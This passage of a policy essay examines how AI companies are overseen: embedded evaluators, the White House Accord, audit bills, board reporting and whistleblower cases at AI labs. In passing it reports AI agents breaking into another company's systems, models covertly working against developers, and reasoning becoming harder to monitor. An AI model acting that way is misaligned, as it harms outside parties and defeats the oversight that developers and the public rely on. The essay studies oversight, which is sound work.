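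Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.
- Those in the third, so far METR, have employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

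SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterward.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its results.

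Several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR story, gives Apollo's terms as an example. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

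OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues could not do most jobs.

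Apollo did obtain the right to explain publicly how OpenAI had limited its work. This matters because readers can put little trust in a reassuring report if they don't know what the evaluators were unable to see.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Shortly before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible later in the talks.

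METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies give it free access to their models. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to survive losing a company's goodwill, but it would find the access much harder to replace.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at at least $1 billion from each company over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and would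 presumably earn less if its reports frightened them.

Companies pay their financial auditors too, and the usual remedy for this conflict of interest is to have the board's audit committee, rather than the chief executive, hire and dismiss the auditors. An AI company could easily do the same with its evaluators. A common fund that every large developer paid into, and that assigned evaluators to companies, would go further because a company could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

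Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. He argues that it has too few staff, close social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. His staffing concern is also reasonable, since Anthropic has roughly 880 employees for each of the six evaluators.

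Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's freedom to publish addresses part of his criticism. Anthropic would also attract a lot of suspicion if it expelled METR just before an awkward report. But his point about authority still holds. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, and Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot remove its supervisors, and they work for an agency that can give the bank orders.

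### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and make sure the models did not hack other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would also assess them. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from all these people and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

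The last layer is useful because it specifies who should receive outside findings. An evaluator who reports only to a safety team may never learn whether a director saw the report. Under the Accord, specific directors should receive it and make sure the company fixes the problem.

The companies have a lot of freedom in how they do this. There is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company also chooses the directors on its committee. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta already had committees that could take on the work, but SpaceX, which owns xAI, would have to create a committee or expand an existing one.

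Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their embedded evaluators to the Accord. This may be fair, since the Accord requires only an independent assessment, whereas Altman had promised something much closer to an employee's access. The danger is that an independent assessment, which is easier to provide, gradually replaces that access.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

A law could require audits even after companies lost interest in them. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor who returns every year can compare a company's promises with its records and notice if standards have slipped. A yearly audit is less suited to catching a problem in a particular model, because companies release several models a year.

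California's SB 813, as introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, so the state would not need to hire hundreds of AI specialists. Certification would be optional, but developers would have a financial reason to seek it, because a certificate would give them some protection from lawsuits if the model later injured someone or damaged property.

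Private certifiers would also compete for customers, and the easiest way to attract them might be to set weaker requirements. The attorney general could withdraw a lenient certifier's license, but would probably learn of the problem only after an accident. By then the certificate might have made it harder for victims to win compensation.

AB 1405, introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and accept complaints about misconduct. The register would not itself stop a dangerous model, but an audit is of little use if anyone can call themselves an AI auditor.

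### A regulator that can block a release

Amodei wants governments to have more power than any of these measures would give them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he groups SB 315 with laws that make companies more transparent, and argues that transparency is no longer enough. He would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Developers of models above a certain amount of computing power would have to let a qualified third party test the models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other risks worse. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model.

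The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The private version resembles SB 813, except that developers could not opt out.

The head of an AI company is asking for binding rules, which weakens the claim that only people hostile to the industry want them. But a strict testing regime might also suit Anthropic, which can afford the tests more easily than a new competitor could.

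Amodei also warns that regulators often know too little to judge complicated trade-offs, that early rules can impose useless paperwork while missing the real dangers, and that a government might block a model for political reasons. He would therefore limit the power to the four named risks and add protections against favoritism. These limits would help, but officials would still have to interpret words like "unacceptable", and a president who wanted to punish a company could probably find a risk to cite.

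### Internal auditors who report to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI companies should have internal auditors, as is common in other large companies. Internal auditors are employees, but they are organisationally independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. The proposal falls between improving the board and bringing in an outside inspector.

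Schuett draws on a standard risk management model with three lines. At an AI company, the teams that build and release models would manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in safety and compliance would advise and challenge them. Internal auditors would check whether both groups were doing their jobs and give the board their own assessment.

This addresses the complaint that directors hear only from managers. Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could find weak risk management practices and be a contact for whistleblowers. As employees, they could read internal messages and follow a project for years, which OpenAI's assessors cannot do.

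The weakness of internal audit is that the company still employs the auditors. They might own its shares, and they would be truly independent only if the board set their pay and protected their jobs. They would also normally have no right to publish their findings, so a board that ignored them would face no public criticism. Schuett accepts that internal audit might not be sufficient, but considers it an obvious first step.

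The White House Accord includes part of this idea. Each company promised an internal team to check its controls, and the board committee is supposed to receive reports from internal auditors. But the team could still answer to the chief executive, and would then lack the independence Schuett considers essential.

### A failed safeguard a week before release

Critics of all these measures reply that an audit changes nothing unless someone with authority has to act on it. Suppose a company plans to release a model in seven days. An auditor tests the system meant to detect when the model tries to break into other organisations' computers, and finds that the system misses 30 of 100 attempts. The managers want to release the model on time and repair the system later.

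| Arrangement | Who pays | Where the finding goes | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic, then the public | Anthropic |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, from its own funds | OpenAI, then the public | OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee |
| White House Accord | Presumably the company | An independent board committee | The company |
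| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Presumably the company | An annual audit, probably after the release | The company |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Presumably the company | The private certifier | The company, though it may lose its certificate |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Whoever orders the audit | The company | The company |
| Amodei's proposed law | Depends on who does the testing | The government | The government |
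| Schuett's internal audit | The company | The board | The board |

At Anthropic, METR could publish the result without permission. Writing a careful report and reviewing redactions could easily take more than a week, so the public might not learn of the failure until after the release. The prospect of publication could still persuade managers to wait. But if the failed safeguard concerned biological weapons, SecureBio might be the one to find the problem, and under its current terms it would need Anthropic's approval to publish.

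An engineer at OpenAI might know why the detection system failed but not be on the approved list. If the engineer contacted Apollo, its staff would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the matter properly, so an engineer who feared for their job might say nothing.

Under the Accord, the finding should reach directors in time. They must make sure the company fixes the problem, but the four commitments set no deadline for doing so. The committee could approve the release on Monday, accept a promise to fix the problem by the end of the month, and reasonably claim to have met its commitments.

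Annual audits would probably miss the failure. If auditors spent four weeks a year at the company, a given release week would have about a 1 in 13 chance of falling during their visit. SB 813 would make the release more expensive, since a company that lost its certificate would lose its protection from lawsuits. The company might go ahead anyway if it expected to earn enough.

Only Amodei's proposal would let someone outside the company stop the release. Even then, a week is a short time for officials to read the evidence, hear the company's reply and make a decision that could survive in court. If they didn't decide in time, the release would have to wait under a rule that requires approval first, as for aircraft, but would go ahead if officials merely had the power to intervene.

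Outside evidence can also help directors who already want to delay a release. A director with no technical training would find it hard to contradict a chief executive who called the model safe, but could point to 30 missed attacks in METR's results. Colleagues who voted for the release could not later claim that nobody had warned them. Evaluators therefore make a capable board more useful, and they depend on such a board when no regulator can block a release. In the example, the directors could delay the model only if somebody told them about the failed test before the week ended.

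## Whether safety concerns reach directors, and what directors do with them

If an engineer sees a safeguard miss 30 of 100 attacks, a director would want to know before voting on a release. Managers, compliance staff, lawyers and the people who write the directors' papers are between the engineer and the board, and any of them can stop the news, often without intending to hide it.

### From an engineer to a board committee

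An engineer who sees a worrying test result may never mention it. The test could contain a mistake, and colleagues who have worked for months toward the release would be unhappy with someone who delayed it over a false alarm. Employees who own valuable shares in the company also have a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with it. Many concerns probably go unreported, and nobody can count them.

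If the engineer does speak up, a manager usually hears first. A good manager reruns the test that afternoon, but one who has promised a release date may decide that the repair can wait. Even honest managers shorten what they pass on, and the shortened versions, though true, can leave out the figure that would make someone postpone a release. The team's report might give the figure of 30 in 100, the head of research might read that detection is below target with a fix under way, and the directors might see monitoring on a list of areas for improvement.

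A hotline lets the engineer report a concern without going through the manager. An outside firm usually takes the call, withholds the caller's name on request, and forwards the report to the company's compliance or personnel staff. Those staff mostly handle harassment, theft and expenses, and would have to ask a technical team, possibly the one the engineer complained about, whether 30 misses in 100 is serious. Anonymity also gives less protection in a small group. If only four people saw the test result, the manager can guess who reported it.

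Serious reports tend to go to the legal department, whose lawyers represent the company, not the employee. They will want to know whether anyone broke the law, and in this example perhaps nobody did. They may investigate under legal privilege, which helps keep the findings out of court but limits who inside the company can read them. They may also ask how the engineer obtained the result and who else has it, which can shift the inquiry from the safeguard to a leak.

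The directors on the responsible committee typically receive a count of reports and a few lines on the most important. Suppose serious concerns have to go through four people in turn, each of whom passes on 80% of those they receive. Only about 41% would reach the committee (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though nobody behaved badly. If the committee reads these summaries once a quarter, a concern that arises a week before a release will usually reach the directors after it, because only one week in thirteen includes a summary.

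The engineer could write to a director personally. Most directors have no staff at the company to look into a technical claim, so they are likely to forward the letter to the general counsel or the chief executive, the people the engineer wanted to avoid. A director with technical knowledge, such as Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano at the OpenAI Foundation, could at least ask to see the test.

### The channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

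OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. Employees can raise concerns with a manager, the personnel or legal staff, or an anonymous hotline. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees can report to government agencies. Publishing it was useful because outsiders can compare the policy with what the company does, and most AI companies had not published theirs at the time.

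Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Under the October 2024 version, staff could anonymously tell the company's Responsible Scaling Officer if they thought Anthropic was breaking the policy. Reports about the officer would go to one or more directors instead, and the officer would regularly update the board on substantial cases and overall trends. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, after admitting earlier that year that some of its severance agreements contained such terms.

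This was a better design than a general hotline because the person receiving the report knew the subject and had a duty to tell the board. But it covered only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thought Anthropic was following an inadequate policy had nothing to report under it. Many of the people who have resigned from AI companies hold roughly this view.

Employees also need a way to raise concerns about the company's leaders. After OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in 2023, the company commissioned an investigation. The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to share what they knew with the investigators, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The investigation found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but it is hard to know how much weight that finding deserves if employees could not speak confidentially.

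### What research says about hotlines

The best evidence suggests that a rising number of hotline reports is a good sign about a company, though directors might read it as a bad one. That evidence comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), in which the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports from roughly a thousand listed American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, the largest supplier of hotlines.

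Companies whose employees used the reporting system more later had fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. A one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between an average company and one whose staff report noticeably more, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Stubben and Welch think that the problems exist whether or not anyone reports them, and that reports let managers fix them before they become expensive.

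The study compares companies and does not show that the hotline caused the difference. Companies whose employees trust them may receive more reports and also behave better for other reasons. All the companies bought their hotline from the same supplier, which benefits from the result. Most reports to such hotlines concern workplace conduct. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of danger from a product that has not yet hurt anyone.

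Even so, the study can help directors interpret the number of hotline reports, which they already receive. The median in NAVEX's own benchmarks is about 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year, so a company with 5,300 staff, like Anthropic, could expect around 80. If the directors of a company that size saw three, they should suspect that people don't trust the hotline. They should also ask how many reports concerned the safety of a model, since all 80 could be about expenses and bullying.

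### Nine cases from 2021 to 2026

Courts and regulators have tested few of technology workers' claims about safety. The table therefore lists what each person reported and how the company responded. It records a director as having received a concern only where someone involved says so.

| Person and date | What they reported | Whether it went to a director | The company's answer | What happened to them |
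|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, Facebook, 2021 | Research on Instagram's harm to teenagers, and weak action on dangerous posts | She went to a regulator, Congress and the press | She misrepresented the research | Had already left |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | An image generator that produced violent and sexualised pictures | He wrote to the board | Use the internal channels; Microsoft later blocked some prompts | Still employed when he wrote |
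| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Weak security against foreign spies | Yes, by his account | His concerns did not lead to his dismissal | OpenAI fired him |
| "Right to Warn" signers, mainly OpenAI, 2024 | Contracts that silence former staff, and a lack of oversight | One had earlier spoken to Altman | OpenAI dropped the contract terms and pointed to its hotline | Most had already left |
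| Jason Sattizahn, Cayce Savage and others, Meta, 2025 | Lawyers suppressed research on children in virtual reality | They went to Congress | The claims were false | Both named witnesses had left |
| Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp, 2025 | Engineers had unchecked access to users' data | Yes, by his account, to Mark Zuckerberg | He performed poorly | Meta fired him; he sued |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | A reckless race to superintelligence | He posted in public | No immediate comment; a senior colleague agreed with him | Resigned |
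| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | Models are becoming harder to monitor | Yes, by Balesni's account | They mishandled sensitive information | OpenAI fired them |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Safety practices far below those of other dangerous industries | He published an essay | A colleague called the core of it correct | Resigned |

In four of the nine cases, someone says they took their concern to one or more directors while working at the company, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a "Right to Warn" signer, had spoken to Altman. But Zuckerberg and Altman are chief executives as well as directors, so an employee who tells one of them has told a director, although the other directors may not know.

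### Facebook, Microsoft and Meta

Haugen worked on a Facebook team that dealt with election misinformation. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to one, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit ahead of safety, and Facebook argued that the same research showed Instagram helped many teenagers with other problems.

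Nobody seriously disputed that the documents were real, so the argument was over what they meant and who should have acted on them. Facebook's researchers had written up their work, so either the information was getting lost on its way to the board, or the directors knew about it and better channels would have changed nothing.

At Microsoft, Jones found what he considered a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, in December 2023. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter. He deleted it and wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, asking for an independent review of how the company handled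 such reports.

OpenAI replied that Jones's technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it had robust internal channels for employees' concerns, and within days it blocked several of the prompts he and reporters had used, a much smaller step than an independent review. By then Jones had spent three months on internal reports and letters, and the visible changes came only after the press published the pictures.

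The Meta researchers who spoke to the Senate in September 2025 alleged that after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers began screening research on young people's safety in virtual reality and sometimes told researchers not to collect evidence of children being harmed. Meta replied that the group had used a few examples to build a false narrative, and that the company had approved nearly 180 studies on related subjects since 2022. If the allegation is true, the lawyers obstructed directors more thoroughly than a lost report would have, because directors can't ask to see research that the company didn't allow.

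Baig, who had led security at WhatsApp, sued Meta the same month. He claimed that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data without proper controls, and that he had warned Zuckerberg in writing before Meta fired him in February 2025. Meta said it fired him for poor performance. The US Labor Department had dismissed his earlier complaint of retaliation, which counts against him but does not settle whether the data was secure.

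### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than humans. In 2023 he wrote a memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had shared the memo with a couple of directors after a serious security incident, and that the personnel department then gave him a formal warning for sharing it.

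In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they were accused of leaking, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, with sensitive details removed, that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

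The warning matters more to a board than the dismissal. A company can reasonably restrict sharing documents with outsiders, but punishing an employee for telling directors about a security problem is much harder to justify, because directors are legally responsible for the company and have no competing interest in its secrets. If the employee's account is accurate, the directors who had read his memo should have asked what happened to him.

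In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, gave up his equity so he could speak freely. Altman said that he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained similar provisions. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

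OpenAI's threat could work without being carried out, since people who stayed silent would never find out whether the company would have acted on it. It also applied to former employees, who are freer to talk than anyone else who has seen the company from inside. Boards commonly approve the plans under which employees receive shares, so OpenAI's directors may well have been able to find the terms in their own board papers.

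The following month seven former and four current OpenAI employees, with one former and one current employee of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn". Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, lists their four demands:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism.
- They should create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators.
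- They should support open criticism, provided that it protects trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against someone who goes public after the official channels have failed.

The signers asked for a route to the board itself, whereas OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline it already had. They also wanted that route to be "verifiably" anonymous, but an employee has to trust that a company's own hotline doesn't record who called.

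Kokotajlo had already suggested to Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and slow its release of new models. Kokotajlo said that Altman seemed to agree but that very little changed. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team and resigned in May 2024, had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. According to Transformer, he complained that his team struggled for computing power even though OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, a promise that a director could have quickly checked against the company's records.

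### The dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had worked on ways to read a model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People can search these steps for signs of a plan to cheat or break into another system. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it out might be more capable, but people would lose much of this evidence.

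*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, reports that in the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and colleagues had written their own version, which he says he discussed with a senior executive and a board member. He also says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing the text with him.

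After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR investigate and made Korbak the main technical contact for the investigation. Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property hidden. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

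On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

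The two sides agree on very little about why:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni understood that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. A company spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

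Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI said Signal was not an approved channel, though its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's fullest answer on 9 October, in a statement reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They wrote that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' own account, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the breach. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, planned to demand an explanation from the company.

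There are reasons to doubt both versions. OpenAI's leaders say they agree that people need to be able to monitor frontier models, and Pachocki had warned in public that this ability was fading, so the company evidently did not forbid that view. A company also has to be able to investigate a leak about its model designs. But OpenAI fired three of its most outspoken safety researchers on the same day, and they say it gave nobody a written explanation. Employees who cannot tell which act led to the firings will probably avoid anything similar to what the three did, whatever OpenAI intended. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations.

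The day before OpenAI answered, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

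They had addressed their letter to people responsible for oversight, but the public reply came from research leaders at the company whose decision they were questioning. The committee's members could have read the investigation file, interviewed the three researchers, and published a short conclusion on whether retaliation had played any part, without disclosing any details about a model. The research leaders could not credibly have done this, but Kolter and Christiano have no job at OpenAI and no vote at its for-profit company, which would have helped people believe them.

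Some of what the researchers feared did not happen. OpenAI included METR among the four organisations in the evaluation programme it announced in November. Its list of employees approved to talk to Apollo also made the rules clearer, though hardly in the way the researchers wanted. An employee who has bad news but is not on the list now knows they are not approved to share it with Apollo.

### People who resign

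Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and resigned on 8 September. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that executives expressed more fear in private than to the press. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

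Coxon thought that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He considered Anthropic's safety work sincere and did not accuse the company of hiding a particular danger. Anthropic did not immediately comment. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, and thought Anthropic was doing its best.

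A hotline would not have helped Coxon. Anthropic's chief executive, who is also a director, had signed a statement in July that society might need the option to slow AI development. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a related petition, according to Korbak and his co-authors. Directors who read the news already knew what worried Coxon. They had to decide whether to give up revenue and a competitive position over it, and no reporting system can settle that decision.

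Robinson's complaint is much more useful to a director, because it is about how the work gets done. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes the essay in which Robinson explained his resignation in October. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft safety or run nuclear reactors. He wanted AI companies to recruit such people and to plan for human error with several layers of protection. He also thought companies should not build much more capable systems until new science can show how those systems behave when nobody is watching.

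Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that the core of this critique was "substantial and correct". Directors could act on part of it almost immediately by asking how many of the company's safety staff have worked in aviation, nuclear power or a similar field, and by telling the chief executive to hire people who have. Mowshowitz thinks that even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for superintelligence. He may be right, but that would be a poor reason not to start building it.

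Others left earlier in the year. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes the February resignations of Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic and wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions, and Zoë Hitzig, who objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Departures on this scale give boards an easy source of information that doesn't depend on managers. A member of the safety committee could interview every safety researcher who leaves, and some who stay, without an executive present. People who have resigned no longer have a job to protect, so they will often say what they left out of a staff survey, unless the company has made them sign an agreement not to.

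### American law on fraud and danger

American whistleblower law grew mostly out of financial scandals, and it protects people who report fraud much better than people who report danger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, requires a listed company's audit committee to have a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential and anonymous ones from employees. It also forbids the company to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, certain other federal frauds, or a breach of SEC rules.

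An accountant at such a company who suspects that it has inflated its revenue therefore has a legally required route to the directors. The act provides no such route for an engineer who suspects that a model can escape its controls, because building a dangerous model is not in itself fraud. The engineer might gain protection if the company had told investors that the controls worked. Haugen's lawyers used this approach when they complained to the SEC that Facebook had misled its shareholders. People who use it have to describe a threat to the public as a threat to the share price, and it does not help them if the company's disclosures were honest.

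The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only the board has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers internal reports but offers weaker remedies. Lawyers may therefore advise a client to contact the SEC first, which delays when directors learn of the problem.

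Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought its staff under Sarbanes-Oxley. OpenAI is still private, so its employees mostly fall outside that act, though SEC rules forbid even private companies from stopping people who want to contact the agency.

### California's route to the directors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on reporting safety concerns at frontier AI companies. It bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law also forbids contracts that prevent them from making such reports.

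Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, though anyone accused in a report does not receive it. This is close to what the "Right to Warn" signers had asked for. It also removes several points where a concern can be stopped before it reaches the board, including a manager's decision that a report made through this channel is too minor to pass on.

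The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably have covered Korbak but perhaps not Coxon, who worked on pretraining. A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The engineer whose detection system missed 30 attacks would have to judge whether one of them could do that much harm.

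SB 53 also doesn't list independent evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. If Korbak lost his job for what he told METR, he might struggle to use the law, even though OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR. Balesni's conversation with a director seems closer to a protected report, but a proposal about future designs may not count as reporting a specific danger. Casar described the three as whistleblowers, which may be right in the ordinary sense of the word, but a court would ask what each had disclosed, to whom, and whether the disclosure contributed to the dismissal.

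Quarterly reporting is also slow for a company that can finish and release a model between reports. The law sets only a minimum, so a board could ask to see reports about an unreleased model within a day, which would take almost no effort. At OpenAI, the reports presumably go to the directors of the for-profit company that develops the models. Kolter should then receive them too, under the terms agreed with the attorneys general.

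### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers a much wider range of workers, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can instead go straight to a public authority. They can go to the press if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act.

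The directive protects reports about breaches of listed kinds of EU law, and from August 2026 the list includes the EU's AI Act. A researcher in a Dublin office could therefore report that a company had ignored its duty to assess a powerful model's systemic risks. As in the United States, employees may lack protection when they report a danger that no rule covers, although the AI Act's duties are broad enough that a serious danger will often involve a breach. European employees have a better route than Californian ones for reporting outside the company, but a worse one for reaching the board, because the directive does not require companies to tell their directors anything.

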